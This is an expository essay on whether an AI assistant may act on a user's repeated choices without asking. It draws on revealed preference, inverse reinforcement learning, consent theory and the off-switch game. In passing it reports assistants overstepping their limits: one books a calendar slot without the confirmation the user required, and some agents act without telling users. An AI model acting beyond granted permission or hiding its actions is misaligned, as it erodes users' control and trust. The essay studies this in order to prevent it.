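# Inferring what users want from repeated choices without treating those choices as standing permission

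## What a repeated choice shows and what permission is

Software assistants that run on large language models can place orders, send messages and edit files for their users, and many keep a record of each user's past requests. An assistant can often predict the next request from this record. Whether it may act on the prediction before the user asks is a separate question, but designers and users easily confuse the two because the same record seems relevant to both.

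Suppose that on ten Fridays in a row, a user tells her assistant to order the same lunch. On the eleventh, she says nothing, and the assistant orders it anyway.

Two bodies of theory deal with what an observer can learn from those ten orders. In economics, a *revealed preference* is one inferred from what a person chose among the options she had. Paul Samuelson proposed the method in 1938 to base the theory of demand on observable purchases instead of utility, which economists could not measure reliably. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. These methods need a model of how the person turns preferences into actions, because a hurried person may choose differently from a careful one with the same preferences.

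Both start from choices and end with an estimate of what someone values. The estimate does not include what that person has permitted. An engineer who then has the assistant take whichever action scores highest on the estimate is in effect substituting a good enough estimate for the user's agreement, perhaps without ever noticing.

### Four claims behind the eleventh order

Someone defending the eleventh order could have any of four claims in mind:

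1. She will probably order this lunch today.
2. She prefers this lunch to the alternatives.
3. She would be glad to find it ordered.
4. The assistant may order it without asking her.

Said quickly, they sound like one thought. They need different evidence, and each can hold while the next one fails.

To forecast this Friday's order, the assistant needs only the past orders and some reason to think this Friday resembles the others. Ten out of ten is good evidence. But suppose she is fasting on the eleventh Friday and has told no one. The forecast is still sensible, because nothing in the record distinguishes that day, and a forecaster who gives a 90% chance should expect to be wrong now and then. Yet today she prefers eating nothing to eating the lunch, and the ten orders are not evidence about that comparison, because she placed each one after deciding to eat. To support a claim about her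 preference, the assistant needs to know what else she could have chosen on those Fridays and whether her circumstances are still the same.

In a second version of the case, she is not fasting, prefers this lunch to everything else within reach, and would have asked for it at half past twelve. She may still want to decide each week, perhaps because she likes looking at the menu or wants to stay free to pick something else, as she would on one Friday in twenty. An unrequested order would bring her the right food but take that decision away from her. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2014) reported how people reacted to "predictive shopping", in which a seller supplies goods based on a customer's previous choices. Most preferred to choose for themselves, though some did not. The result is twelve years old and predates conversational assistants, so the proportions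 may well have changed. The finding that people differ is more likely to hold, and ten identical orders do not show which arrangement a given user would prefer.

A newer experiment shows how much the difference can matter even when the assistant gets everything else right. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and working professionals to read scenarios, including logs of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week. In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the assistant to get her confirmation before adding any review session to her calendar. On Day 2 the assistant asks before booking, but on Day 4 it books first and tells her afterwards. The slot is free and the entry is correct. When an assistant switched from the degree of initiative the user wanted to one she did not, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points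 on a five-point scale. When it switched the other way, trust rose by only 1.27 points. One participant saw no major harm but still trusted the assistant less "because it handled things differently from what was requested".

That user had explicitly said she wanted to confirm each booking, which the lunch user has not, and the participants were judging an assistant on paper. The drop may therefore overstate the harm of an unrequested lunch. Still, it shows that a correct outcome can be unwelcome. Evidence that the lunch user would be glad could come from her reaction on an earlier occasion when the assistant acted first, or from a remark of hers on the subject. The ten Fridays contain neither. She asked first every time, so she never had an unrequested lunch to react to.

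Suppose, finally, that she would be delighted, but she shares the account with a colleague. They split the bill and have agreed that each may order lunch on the account. The colleague never agreed to let a program spend from it on its own initiative. Even if she were certain to be delighted, that would not show that the colleague had agreed, so the assistant needs evidence about who may authorise the charge.

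Even if the account is hers alone, correctly predicting that the lunch would please her is different from having her permission. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) gives the standard philosophical view that consent is a way of giving permission or waiving a right. *Permissive Consent* (2016) sets out rival views of what consent is: a mental act, a mental act together with behaviour that signals it, or a performative like promising or commanding. The paper argues that all of these views are mistaken, some more than others. Their disagreement matters less for the lunch, because on each of them consent is something she does, and a disposition to be pleased is not an act, even if the assistant has predicted it correctly.

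Permission can also outlast the preference. If she once said "order my lunch every Friday until I tell you to stop" and then forgot, the assistant is allowed to order on the day of the fast, but she will be annoyed to find the food at her desk. So an assistant with permission can still use good predictions, if only to know when to check with her before ordering.

Even something as small as a lunch can call for asking first. People often expect to be asked where nobody's rights are clearly at stake. *The Scope of Consent*, a draft philosophical essay, gives the example of sitting down next to a stranger on a park bench. The stranger may have no right to object, but politeness still requires asking. Buying the eleventh lunch without asking goes further, because it spends her money.

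### Permission, scope and the default

*One-time permission* is the user's agreement to a single action now. She gave it with each of her ten Friday instructions. *Standing permission* is her agreement that the assistant may take a stated kind of action in the future without asking each time, as in "order this every Friday". The *default action* is what the assistant does when she says nothing.

A user asks her assistant to order lunch on ten Fridays, and on the eleventh it orders without being asked. The default has changed from doing nothing to ordering, so she now has to speak up if she doesn't want lunch. If nobody told her about the change, she has no reason to speak up. An assistant that changes its own default this way shifts a burden onto the user, even in a week when it guesses right.

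In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose one of three settings for each of several kinds of action. "Do it automatically" let the assistant proceed without checking, which is a standing permission. "Ask me first" made it pause for a decision, so each action needed a one-time permission. "Never" blocked that kind of action for the rest of the session. One item covered a fee of under $40 that the assistant had to pay to finish a task the user had set. Another covered an optional add-on that the assistant decided to buy because it thought the user's trip would go more smoothly. Both are small purchases, but a user can sensibly allow one and forbid the other.

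This is a matter of *scope*, meaning the actions, objects, amounts and period that a permission covers. Scope is hard to infer from a pattern. If the ten orders did amount to a standing permission, it might cover the same dish at the same price, the same dish at any price, or the nearest substitute when the restaurant has run out. It might or might not extend to a Friday when she works from home. Ten identical orders are consistent with all of these. An explicit grant at least gives the assistant words to interpret, and she can correct them.

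Explicit permission has a structure that a pattern of choices cannot show. In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha distinguishes two ways of attaching a condition. A person can limit what her consent covers, waiving some of her rights and keeping others, or she can make the consent itself conditional, so that she waives nothing unless the condition holds. "Order my lunch, but spend no more than $15" is naturally read as limited coverage, and a $20 order oversteps a permission that exists. "If my noon meeting is cancelled, order my lunch" is more naturally read as conditional consent, so if the meeting goes ahead, there is no permission to order lunch at all.

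OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls for the assistant and user to agree on a scope. The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as money spent or data accessed), when the assistant must stop for approval, and when the scope expires. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London with everything booked through her saved travel account. The recommended reply first proposes limits, including a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to finish, and asks whether they are right. The document rules out actions beyond the scope even when they seem to be in the user's best interest, so in effect it holds that the third claim on the list above does not establish the fourth. It describes intended conduct and is not evidence of how the models actually behave.

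The same document tells the assistant to use the user's history, where it has any, to work out what an instruction means. This doesn't conflict with refusing to treat past choices as permission, because the history only fills in the details of a request the user has made. If she types "the usual, please" on the eleventh Friday, the assistant can work out what to buy from her ten earlier orders, and it would be obtuse to ask. If she says nothing that Friday, she has made no request for the assistant to interpret.

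*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that take the initiative, builds a similar separation into a formal model. The agent holds a belief about the user's goals and needs, which it revises after everything she does, including what she accepts and rejects. It also keeps a ledger of the permissions she has granted, which records the objects, purposes and actions each one covers and when it expires. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a revocation alters the ledger. Ten Friday orders would make the agent almost certain of what she wants, but would add no standing permission to the ledger. Even a confident estimate that she would grant one is still a belief. Because the ledger limits which actions are available, instead of adding a penalty to the forbidden ones, no expected benefit can make up for a missing permission, though the agent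 may still ask for it.

Tang and colleagues state this as a design rule, so it will not persuade a critic who thinks that the ten orders *are* an act of consent. The critic can draw on a respectable tradition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing consent to government, says that people can consent through an ongoing series of acts as well as a single one, and that they can do so tacitly, by conduct or silence. The critic can argue that ten orders are such a series.

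Her repeated lunch orders don't amount to standing permission, mainly because each was for one lunch on one day, and none was about who should decide next week. What she knew also matters. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists among the field's open questions in what respects a person must be informed for her consent to count. It is hard to think of an answer that would make her tenth order consent to a policy when nobody has told her that it starts one.

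The critic's argument gets stronger if the assistant keeps placing unrequested orders and the user doesn't object. Suppose she finds the eleventh lunch at her desk, eats it and says nothing, and the same happens on the next two Fridays. If she noticed that the assistant was ordering without being asked and could easily have objected, her silence begins to suggest permission, and the law of agency has rules for such situations. But her silence doesn't justify the eleventh order, which the assistant placed before she had anything to object to.

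### The cost of asking

However, an assistant that asks every time saves its user little work, because she must still remember that it is Friday, read the question and answer it. OpenAI concedes that confirming every step would often be impractical, and adds that a scope so narrow that the user must approve trivial actions could train her to approve everything. Users tire of permission requests, and developers of coding agents have responded with modes that ask less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that, because of this fatigue, a long run of clicks on "allow" is not in itself evidence that a user wants the system to decide for her.

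Sunstein makes the objection stronger than a complaint about convenience. He points out that many people prefer not to choose and would pay someone they trust to make decisions about their health or retirement plans. Insisting that they choose anyway can itself be paternalistic. For the most part, he would decide whether to make people choose by weighing the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors, though he allows that people also learn what they value by choosing. By that standard, a cheap lunch that she almost always wants is about as good a case as there is for acting without asking. A user who wants lunch handled has a legitimate complaint if the assistant keeps asking.

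Participants in the study by Oh and colleagues also wanted the assistant to do a lot for them, and one wanted to "delegate as much as possible to the agent". When unrequested help was correct but competed with work in progress, they accepted it in only 26.7% of cases. When the assistant did the work during idle time, they accepted it in 97.8% of cases, even though the result needed revision the next morning. So people can welcome initiative and still resent an assistant that goes further than they asked.

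An assistant can save the user some of the effort of a repeated order without any new permission. Oh and colleagues distinguish three depths of intervention: preparing something, suggesting it, and executing it without further confirmation. On the eleventh Friday, the assistant could fill the basket and offer the order for a single tap. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) makes a similar distinction for stored information. Its scheme lets a one-off choice inform later recommendations, but only an explicit preference can be kept as a lasting one, and only for the task it came from. The scheme has no category for a choice that someone has made ten times without stating a preference.

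An assistant can also ask fewer questions by looking up what it can. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that an instruction relies on assumptions, such as that only one reservation fits the name the user gave. Under their standard, an agent may act once, for each assumption, it has seen that the assumption holds, the user has settled it, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while she can still undo the action. The agent might learn from her calendar that she is out of the office on Friday, but it can't look up whether she wants to decide for herself.

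The assistant could order lunch, message her, and give her ten minutes to cancel, but it may not reliably send the message. When Zhao and colleagues made an action reversible for 13 older agents, those that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 that acted despite a count showing a second matching record, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The researchers' standard also assumes that the user gave an instruction, and on the eleventh Friday there was none. A chance to cancel limits the harm from a mistaken order but doesn't settle whether the assistant was entitled to place it.

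The user's ten orders justify confidently predicting the next one and filling the basket in advance. They don't mean she has agreed to the assistant placing the order, but having to ask her every week defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant. What does the assistant need, besides the repeated orders, before it may place the next one?

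## Ten identical orders under revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

A designer who hopes to use an estimate of the user's preferences in place of her permission can draw on two well-developed methods, revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both can be worked by hand for a user who has ordered noodles for ten Friday lunches from a restaurant that also sells a salad. The ten orders are consistent under revealed preference. With IRL, on its usual assumptions, the assistant can be more than 99.99% sure that she prefers noodles. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may order without asking her.

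### What the consistency test can catch

In Samuelson's approach, a shopper who can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys one reveals that she prefers it to the other. Data can contradict this idea when it is combined with the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if a shopper ever chooses A when she could have had B, she never chooses B when she could have had A. Someone who buys noodles one week and salad the next violates the axiom if both were on the menu and affordable each week. She doesn't violate it if the noodles had sold out in the second week.

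A violation requires at least two different choices. The lunch user made the same choice ten times, so she passes, and she would pass after any number of Fridays. So would a user who dislikes noodles but always taps the first item on the list, or one whose faulty app sends the noodle order whatever she taps. Economists learn something from the test when prices and incomes vary enough that a shopper with no settled preferences would soon contradict herself, but a user who orders by reflex never would.

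The test can also classify reasonable choices as inconsistent. If she picks the salad from an unchanged menu on the eleventh Friday, she violates the axiom, though it is normal to want a change after ten bowls of noodles. An economist could avoid this result by treating "noodles after ten weeks of noodles" as a different good from "noodles". But if the economist treats every Friday as a new situation, no choice can contradict another, so the test can never find a violation.

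The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised deeper objections over more than two decades. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that the approach still relied on the psychology its proponents claimed to do without. Purchases reveal preferences only if people choose what they prefer, and purchases alone can't establish that. His example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. If they stay silent out of loyalty, an observer who relies on their choices alone will infer the wrong preferences.

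In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that choices can be consistent or inconsistent only in relation to what the person is trying to do. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. She picks nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which looks like a contradiction unless one knows that she considers it rude to take the last apple.

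Sen's example in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) comes closest to the lunch. A guest at a garden party sees the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host steered him into it, but he won't rush to take it himself, so he sits in a worse one. An observer who equates choice with preference concludes that he likes the worse chair better. On Sen's account, the guest cares about who did the choosing as well as who ends up in which chair. Sen called a description that includes the process a "comprehensive outcome", and a description of the end result alone a "culmination outcome".

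The lunch user may differ from that guest, who wants the chair but doesn't want to be the one who takes it. She wants the noodles and perhaps also wants to order them herself. For both people, the value of the outcome depends on who brings it about. The guest's behavior is odd enough to make an observer wonder, but the ten lunch orders don't look odd because she chose every time.

### How ten orders become near-certainty

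Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in 2000. An algorithm has to find a reward function that accounts for an expert's actions, given a record of those actions and the situations she took them in. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two reasons for wanting such a function: scientists could use it to model how people and animals learn, and engineers could use it to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain". Ng and Russell saw an advantage over plain copying because a reward function often describes the behaviour more concisely. A driver who knows the destination, and not just the turns, can find another route when a road closes.

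Engineers wanted reward functions so that machines could act on them. This is usually harmless with expert demonstrations, because someone who shows a robot how to load a dishwasher normally wants the robot to load it. But the lunch user was only ordering lunch, not showing a machine what to do.

The algorithm also needs a *behavioural model*, an account of how the person gets from what she values to what she does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three models that are most common in the field. One has the person always act optimally. Another, *maximal causal entropy*, has her trade reward against keeping her behaviour varied. In *Boltzmann rationality*, she makes mistakes, but rarely makes costly ones. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the Boltzmann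 model in a form that suits the lunch. For a single choice with a known result, the probability that she picks option c from the set of options C is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

Here r is the reward and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option.

The assistant considers two hypotheses: noodles are worth 1 unit more to her than salad, or 1 unit less. Before the first Friday, it assigns probability 0.5 to each. With β = 1, she orders noodles with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, if she prefers them, and with probability 1/(e + 1), about 0.27, if she prefers salad. One order of noodles is therefore e (about 2.72) times as likely if she prefers noodles as if she prefers salad, so it raises the assistant's belief that she prefers noodles from 0.5 to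 about 0.73.

If the ten orders are independent, their ratios multiply to e¹⁰, or about 22,026 to 1 in favour of noodles, which puts the belief at about 0.99995.

That figure assumes that her ten choices were independent, that her preferences stayed the same throughout, that the assistant knows what else she could have chosen, that the Boltzmann formula describes how she chooses, and that the reward depends on the lunch, regardless of who orders it. Each assumption is reasonable as a first approximation, and a programmer can adopt all five in a few lines of standard code without stating any of them.

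Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt. If she thought about lunch on the first Friday and repeated her order from then on, orders two to ten would have matched the first whichever dish she prefers. They would therefore carry no information about her preference, and the belief would stay at 0.73. Most people fall somewhere between choosing afresh every week and always repeating themselves. The table gives the results if, from the second Friday on, she has a fixed probability of repeating last week's order without thinking and otherwise chooses afresh.

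| Chance that she repeats last week's order without thinking | Belief that she prefers noodles | Forecast that she orders noodles on the eleventh Friday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The more her orders come from habit, the better the assistant can predict them and the less it can infer about what she likes. If she chooses afresh every week, the assistant is almost certain that she prefers noodles but only 73% sure that she will order them, because the model predicts that she will choose the salad about one Friday in four. If she acts purely from habit, the assistant can predict her order exactly but can infer much less about her preferences. Taking the belief from the top row and the forecast from the bottom row would therefore combine incompatible assumptions about how she chooses.

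A larger gap in value, which the designer sets, would make both the belief and the forecast high. With a gap of 5 units and fresh choices every week, the belief is practically 1 and the forecast is 0.99. But ten identical orders are hardly enough to distinguish this user from one who merely repeats her first order. If the assistant starts out undecided about which dish the user prefers, a run of ten noodle orders has a probability of 0.47 for the first user and 0.50 for the second.

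The same is true of β. It multiplies the reward in the formula, so a user who chooses more erratically looks the same as one with a weaker preference. At β = 0.1, ten independent orders carry as much information as one order did at β = 1, and the belief again reaches only 0.73.

Preferences can also change. If there is a one-in-twenty chance each week that her ranking of the two dishes flips, older orders count for less, and the belief that she prefers the noodles levels off at about 0.97 after the latest order. For the coming Friday it is about 0.92, since she may change her mind in the meantime. A hundred more noodle orders would not raise either number, so an assistant using this model always has some reason to check.

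### Different users, same orders

An assistant cannot learn how a user chooses from her behaviour alone, so the same data cannot replace an assumed formula. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this using a model that splits a person into two parts: a reward function, and a *planner* that turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her good sense, biases and lapses. The observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

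The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. The paper's three examples of degenerate explanations also apply to the lunch orders. In the first, the user values nothing and simply orders noodles. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she did and 0 for anything else, and she maximises that reward perfectly. In the third, she gets a reward of −1 for what she did and reliably picks the worst option. All three explanations fit the ten orders and predict the same eleventh.

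Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. Even an assistant with that knowledge can't work out what she wants. They add that, without assumptions about her rationality, any way of acting on her behalf risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and in any reasonable programming language the degenerate explanations are among the simplest. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves the length almost unchanged, so "she likes noodles and chooses sensibly" is about as simple as "she hates noodles and chooses perversely". They also argue, but don't prove,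 that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones.

Nobody designing a lunch assistant seriously considers the perverse user. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and want designers to build some in. They compare this to Hume's point that no description of what is the case can, by itself, establish what ought to be. A designer who builds in such assumptions can rule out the perverse user, but part of the resulting estimate then comes from the designer's view of what a sensible person is like, which the user may not share.

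The explanation that rewards her for doing what she did isn't absurd, because it makes her perfectly rational and fits the ten orders exactly as well as a reward function that simply values noodles. Read literally, it rewards her own act of asking for noodles, so noodles that arrive without her asking earn nothing.

Some ambiguity remains even if the user is perfectly rational. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward function, because someone who doesn't care about the result could do anything, including what she did. Watching her in several environments narrows the possibilities. If she still orders the noodles after their price rises by $5, or after a new restaurant opens, the assistant learns more than it would from another Friday order under the same conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann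 warn that observing more environments does not necessarily remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing how rational she is.

Skalse and Abate (2023) found in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the harm done by a slightly wrong behavioural model depends on what the designer needs from the estimate. If the assistant only has to find the best course of action, the Boltzmann model works even if the real user follows a different rule, as long as that rule gives every action some chance and her best actions the highest chance. If the assistant has to rank all courses of action correctly, the designer can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes she always acts optimally tolerates no error under either standard.

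These results describe what an algorithm learns from unlimited data, so they overstate what an assistant can learn from ten orders. They still suggest that a fairly crude model is enough for an assistant that only reorders the noodles, since it needs to know just her favourite dish. But choosing a substitute when the noodles run out requires knowing how she ranks the other dishes.

Skalse and Abate (2024) later measured how large the errors can get in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They used a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, where two functions rank all courses of action identically, to 1. If an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which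 is already a serious disagreement. Suppose the user eats cheaply on Fridays because she is saving for a good dinner on Saturdays. An assistant that misjudges how far ahead she looks could conclude that she likes cheap food.

Those are worst cases. Skalse and Abate proved that a guarantee is missing, but they didn't prove that a typical assistant will be badly wrong. They also note that a designer may be able to avoid some of these failures by restricting the reward functions considered. Choosing between two dishes on one menu is a very restricted problem, and an ordinary IRL method will probably infer the preference for noodles correctly.

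### An option she never had

Even if the assistant is right about the noodles, it may be wrong about which options she was choosing from, a mistake that Freedman and colleagues studied. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both infers that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

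They also ran simulations in which a person crossed small grid worlds with patches of lava, and a robot inferred her reward function from the path she took. For every kind of mistake the robot made about her options, the median loss was zero. The mean loss was by far the largest, at 2.06, when each of their lists had paths the other lacked and the best path was only on the robot's. When the robot's list contained all of her paths and some extra ones, including the best, the mean loss was 0.23. In one of the bad cases, she took the less dangerous of two poor paths. The robot wrongly assumed that she could have taken shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that she was seeking out lava and long walks, when she wanted to avoid both.

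The same kind of mistake matters for standing permission. Suppose the ordering app has always had a "repeat every Friday" button, and the user has ordered by hand ten times. If she knew about the button, she chose a one-off order over a standing one each time. Suppose also that she had only those two options, and that a one-off order is worth either 1 unit more or 1 unit less to her than a standing one. The arithmetic is then the same as for noodles and salad, and ten manual orders make the assistant 99.995% sure that she does *not* want a standing order. If she never noticed the button, that conclusion is as unreliable as the one about the peanuts. If there was no button, her orders don't show whether she wants a standing order. Ordering by hand doesn't show in any of these cases that she wants the orders to continue without her.

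Most assistants had no button for "let the assistant do it from now on", and their designers know it. The assistant's list of her options is then right: she could ask for noodles, ask for something else, or ask for nothing. Its estimate of how much she likes noodles is also sound. Freedman and colleagues separate the options the person had from the actions the robot can take, and here the assistant can do something that was never among her options, which is to order noodles without a request from her. It makes the mistake of scoring that action using the value it learned for "she asks for noodles and gets them". She neither chose nor turned down letting the assistant order from now on, because that wasn't an option on any of the ten Fridays.

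An obvious repair is to make the reward depend on who initiated the order, as Sen's comprehensive outcomes would suggest. Let a lunch be worth u when she asks for it and u + w when the assistant orders it unasked. Then w is negative if she minds and positive if she is relieved to have one less thing to do. In every option she faced, any order was one she asked for, so w doesn't appear in the Boltzmann formula for those ten choices, and the orders are exactly as probable if w is −3 as if it is 0.5. If the designer's prior for w doesn't depend on how much she likes noodles, the assistant's beliefs about w will be the same after ten such orders, or a thousand, as they were before the first.

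Yet the decision depends on w. If she is going to ask for noodles at half past twelve anyway, the assistant is comparing u + w for ordering now with u for waiting, so the value of the noodles cancels out. A designer who thinks w is equally likely to be −3 or 0.5 will have the assistant wait, since the average is −1.25. A designer who thinks w is equally likely to be −0.5 or 1 will have it order, since the average is 0.25. The ten lunches don't affect either decision. Leaving w out of the model amounts to being certain that it is zero, and then even the smallest saving of effort will make the assistant order.

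One way to learn about w is to ask other users. If most people who eat the same lunch every week say they would like it automated, her ten orders do raise the odds that she would too. This inference is legitimate, but it depends on the other users' answers. The assistant would learn only that she would probably be glad, so the ledger of permissions in Tang and colleagues' scheme would still have no entry.

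The assistant could also create the missing variation by ordering one Friday without being asked and watching how she reacts, but it would have to place that order without knowing whether it is allowed to. It could instead ask her, and the off-switch game offers a way to calculate the value of her answer.

### Better models and unformed preferences

Many of the negative results on IRL concern algorithms that have the wrong model of how people choose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an algorithm with the right model of a person's irrationality can learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. In a version of the lunch example, a perfectly rational user orders noodles every time, whether she prefers them slightly or strongly, so her orders don't show how strong the preference is. If a Boltzmann user with β = 1 picks the salad on one Friday in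 four, the algorithm can infer that noodles are worth about 1.1 units more to her. If she picks it on one Friday in twenty, the gap is about 2.9.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. In small random environments, every bias they tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make the person more informative than a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in almost the same way whatever her reward, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead behaved differently when she cared more about speed, which gave the algorithm about half the information it needed to identify her reward.

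The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm treat systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. But in many cases, assuming the right kind of bias gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality, even when the assumed severity was wrong. The people were all simulated because the researchers needed to know the true reward to check the algorithm's inferences, and nobody can look that up for a real person.

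This reply is right about the lunch user's noodles. An assistant that models her habit correctly will report 0.73 when that is all the evidence supports, and it will pay close attention on the day she picks something else. But a bias affects how she chooses among the options she is given. None of those options had the assistant acting first, so no account of her biases will make her orders depend on w. A record that included more than her orders might help. If she had once typed "can't you just do this every week?", the assistant should take it very seriously, but then she would have raised the matter herself.

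She may also have no view yet about having lunch ordered for her. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that designers wrongly assume users already know what they want and only need to be asked. They sort a product's features by what a person needs before she can form a preference. A question is enough for some features, such as price, but others require examples, and technical ones require an explanation. In their study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten of its features. All 25 asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

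Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who start with few preferences and form more as they talk to an agent. None of the five language models they tested led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any of three product areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the full list of preferences in advance and 27.6% when it had to help the shopper discover them. Those scores will become outdated as models improve. The results with shopper history are more relevant to an assistant that relies on past choices. Both models tested with the history were less accurate with it than without it in all three areas, and on clothing GPT-4.1 mini fell from 42% to 34%.

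The benchmark is simpler than real life in one respect: each simulated shopper has a fixed target item from the start and never revises a preference once she has formed it. A real user may not yet have a preference about whether the assistant should handle her lunches. She may be able to form one only after it has happened once or twice, just as she may have to see a sweater before she can judge it. In that case, w has no value yet, so the assistant can't estimate it from ten orders or from a better model of her biases. The assistant could instead offer to order the noodles once, next Friday, and ask her afterwards how she found it. If she agrees, she has given permission for that order only, and her answer will be the assistant's first evidence of how she feels about a lunch she didn't order herself.

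## The off-switch game and the value of asking

An assistant that asks "Noodles today?" takes a few seconds of the user's time and may learn that she is fasting. Whether the question is worth asking depends on how likely the assistant is to guess wrong without it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical setting for such exchanges, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*.

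In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and then see what the other did. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. It learns what the person values because it can't maximise their shared reward otherwise.

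The assistance game corrects two faults in plain IRL. A robot that adopted a person's reward function would want coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game gets the coffee for her. Plain IRL also assumes that she acts as if she were alone, though she might act differently in order to teach. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Alone, she would make two staples. A robot that started with no information about her preferences would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. To teach this way, she must know that the robot is learning from her.

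The paper also models apprenticeship as a game with a learning phase, in which person and robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. An assistant built this way could treat the ten Fridays as lessons and the eleventh as deployment. The rules of the game set the change of phase, so she never has to agree to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies need depend only on the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. What she has said about permission can then affect the assistant only by changing that belief, unless the designer records permissions as part of the state.

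Later versions of the off-switch game change the order of play. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the machine sees the person's action in each turn before choosing its own. A lunch assistant that waited until after the time its user normally orders could count her silence as evidence that she doesn't want lunch that day.

### What her answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice between acting and asking as a single-round game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, which gives her U, switch itself off, which gives her 0, or tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off. In the lunch example, U is how much better off she would be today with the noodles than without them.

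If she is rational, she says yes when U is positive and no when it is negative. Asking therefore gives her whichever is larger, U or 0, and the assistant expects E[max(U, 0)]. Without asking, it has to make one choice based on its average estimate, which gives max(E[U], 0). The value of letting her decide is the difference:

V = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

V can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. When E[U] is positive, the assistant would have ordered without asking, and V equals E[max(−U, 0)]. This is the probability that she would have said no, multiplied by how bad the lunch would have been for her, on average, on those days. Asking is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks both answers are possible.

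If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

V = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, there is a 16% chance that she doesn't want the lunch, and V is about 0.083. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the chance is about 3 in 100,000 and V is about 0.000002. A belief four times as sharp makes her answer worth less than a forty-thousandth as much.

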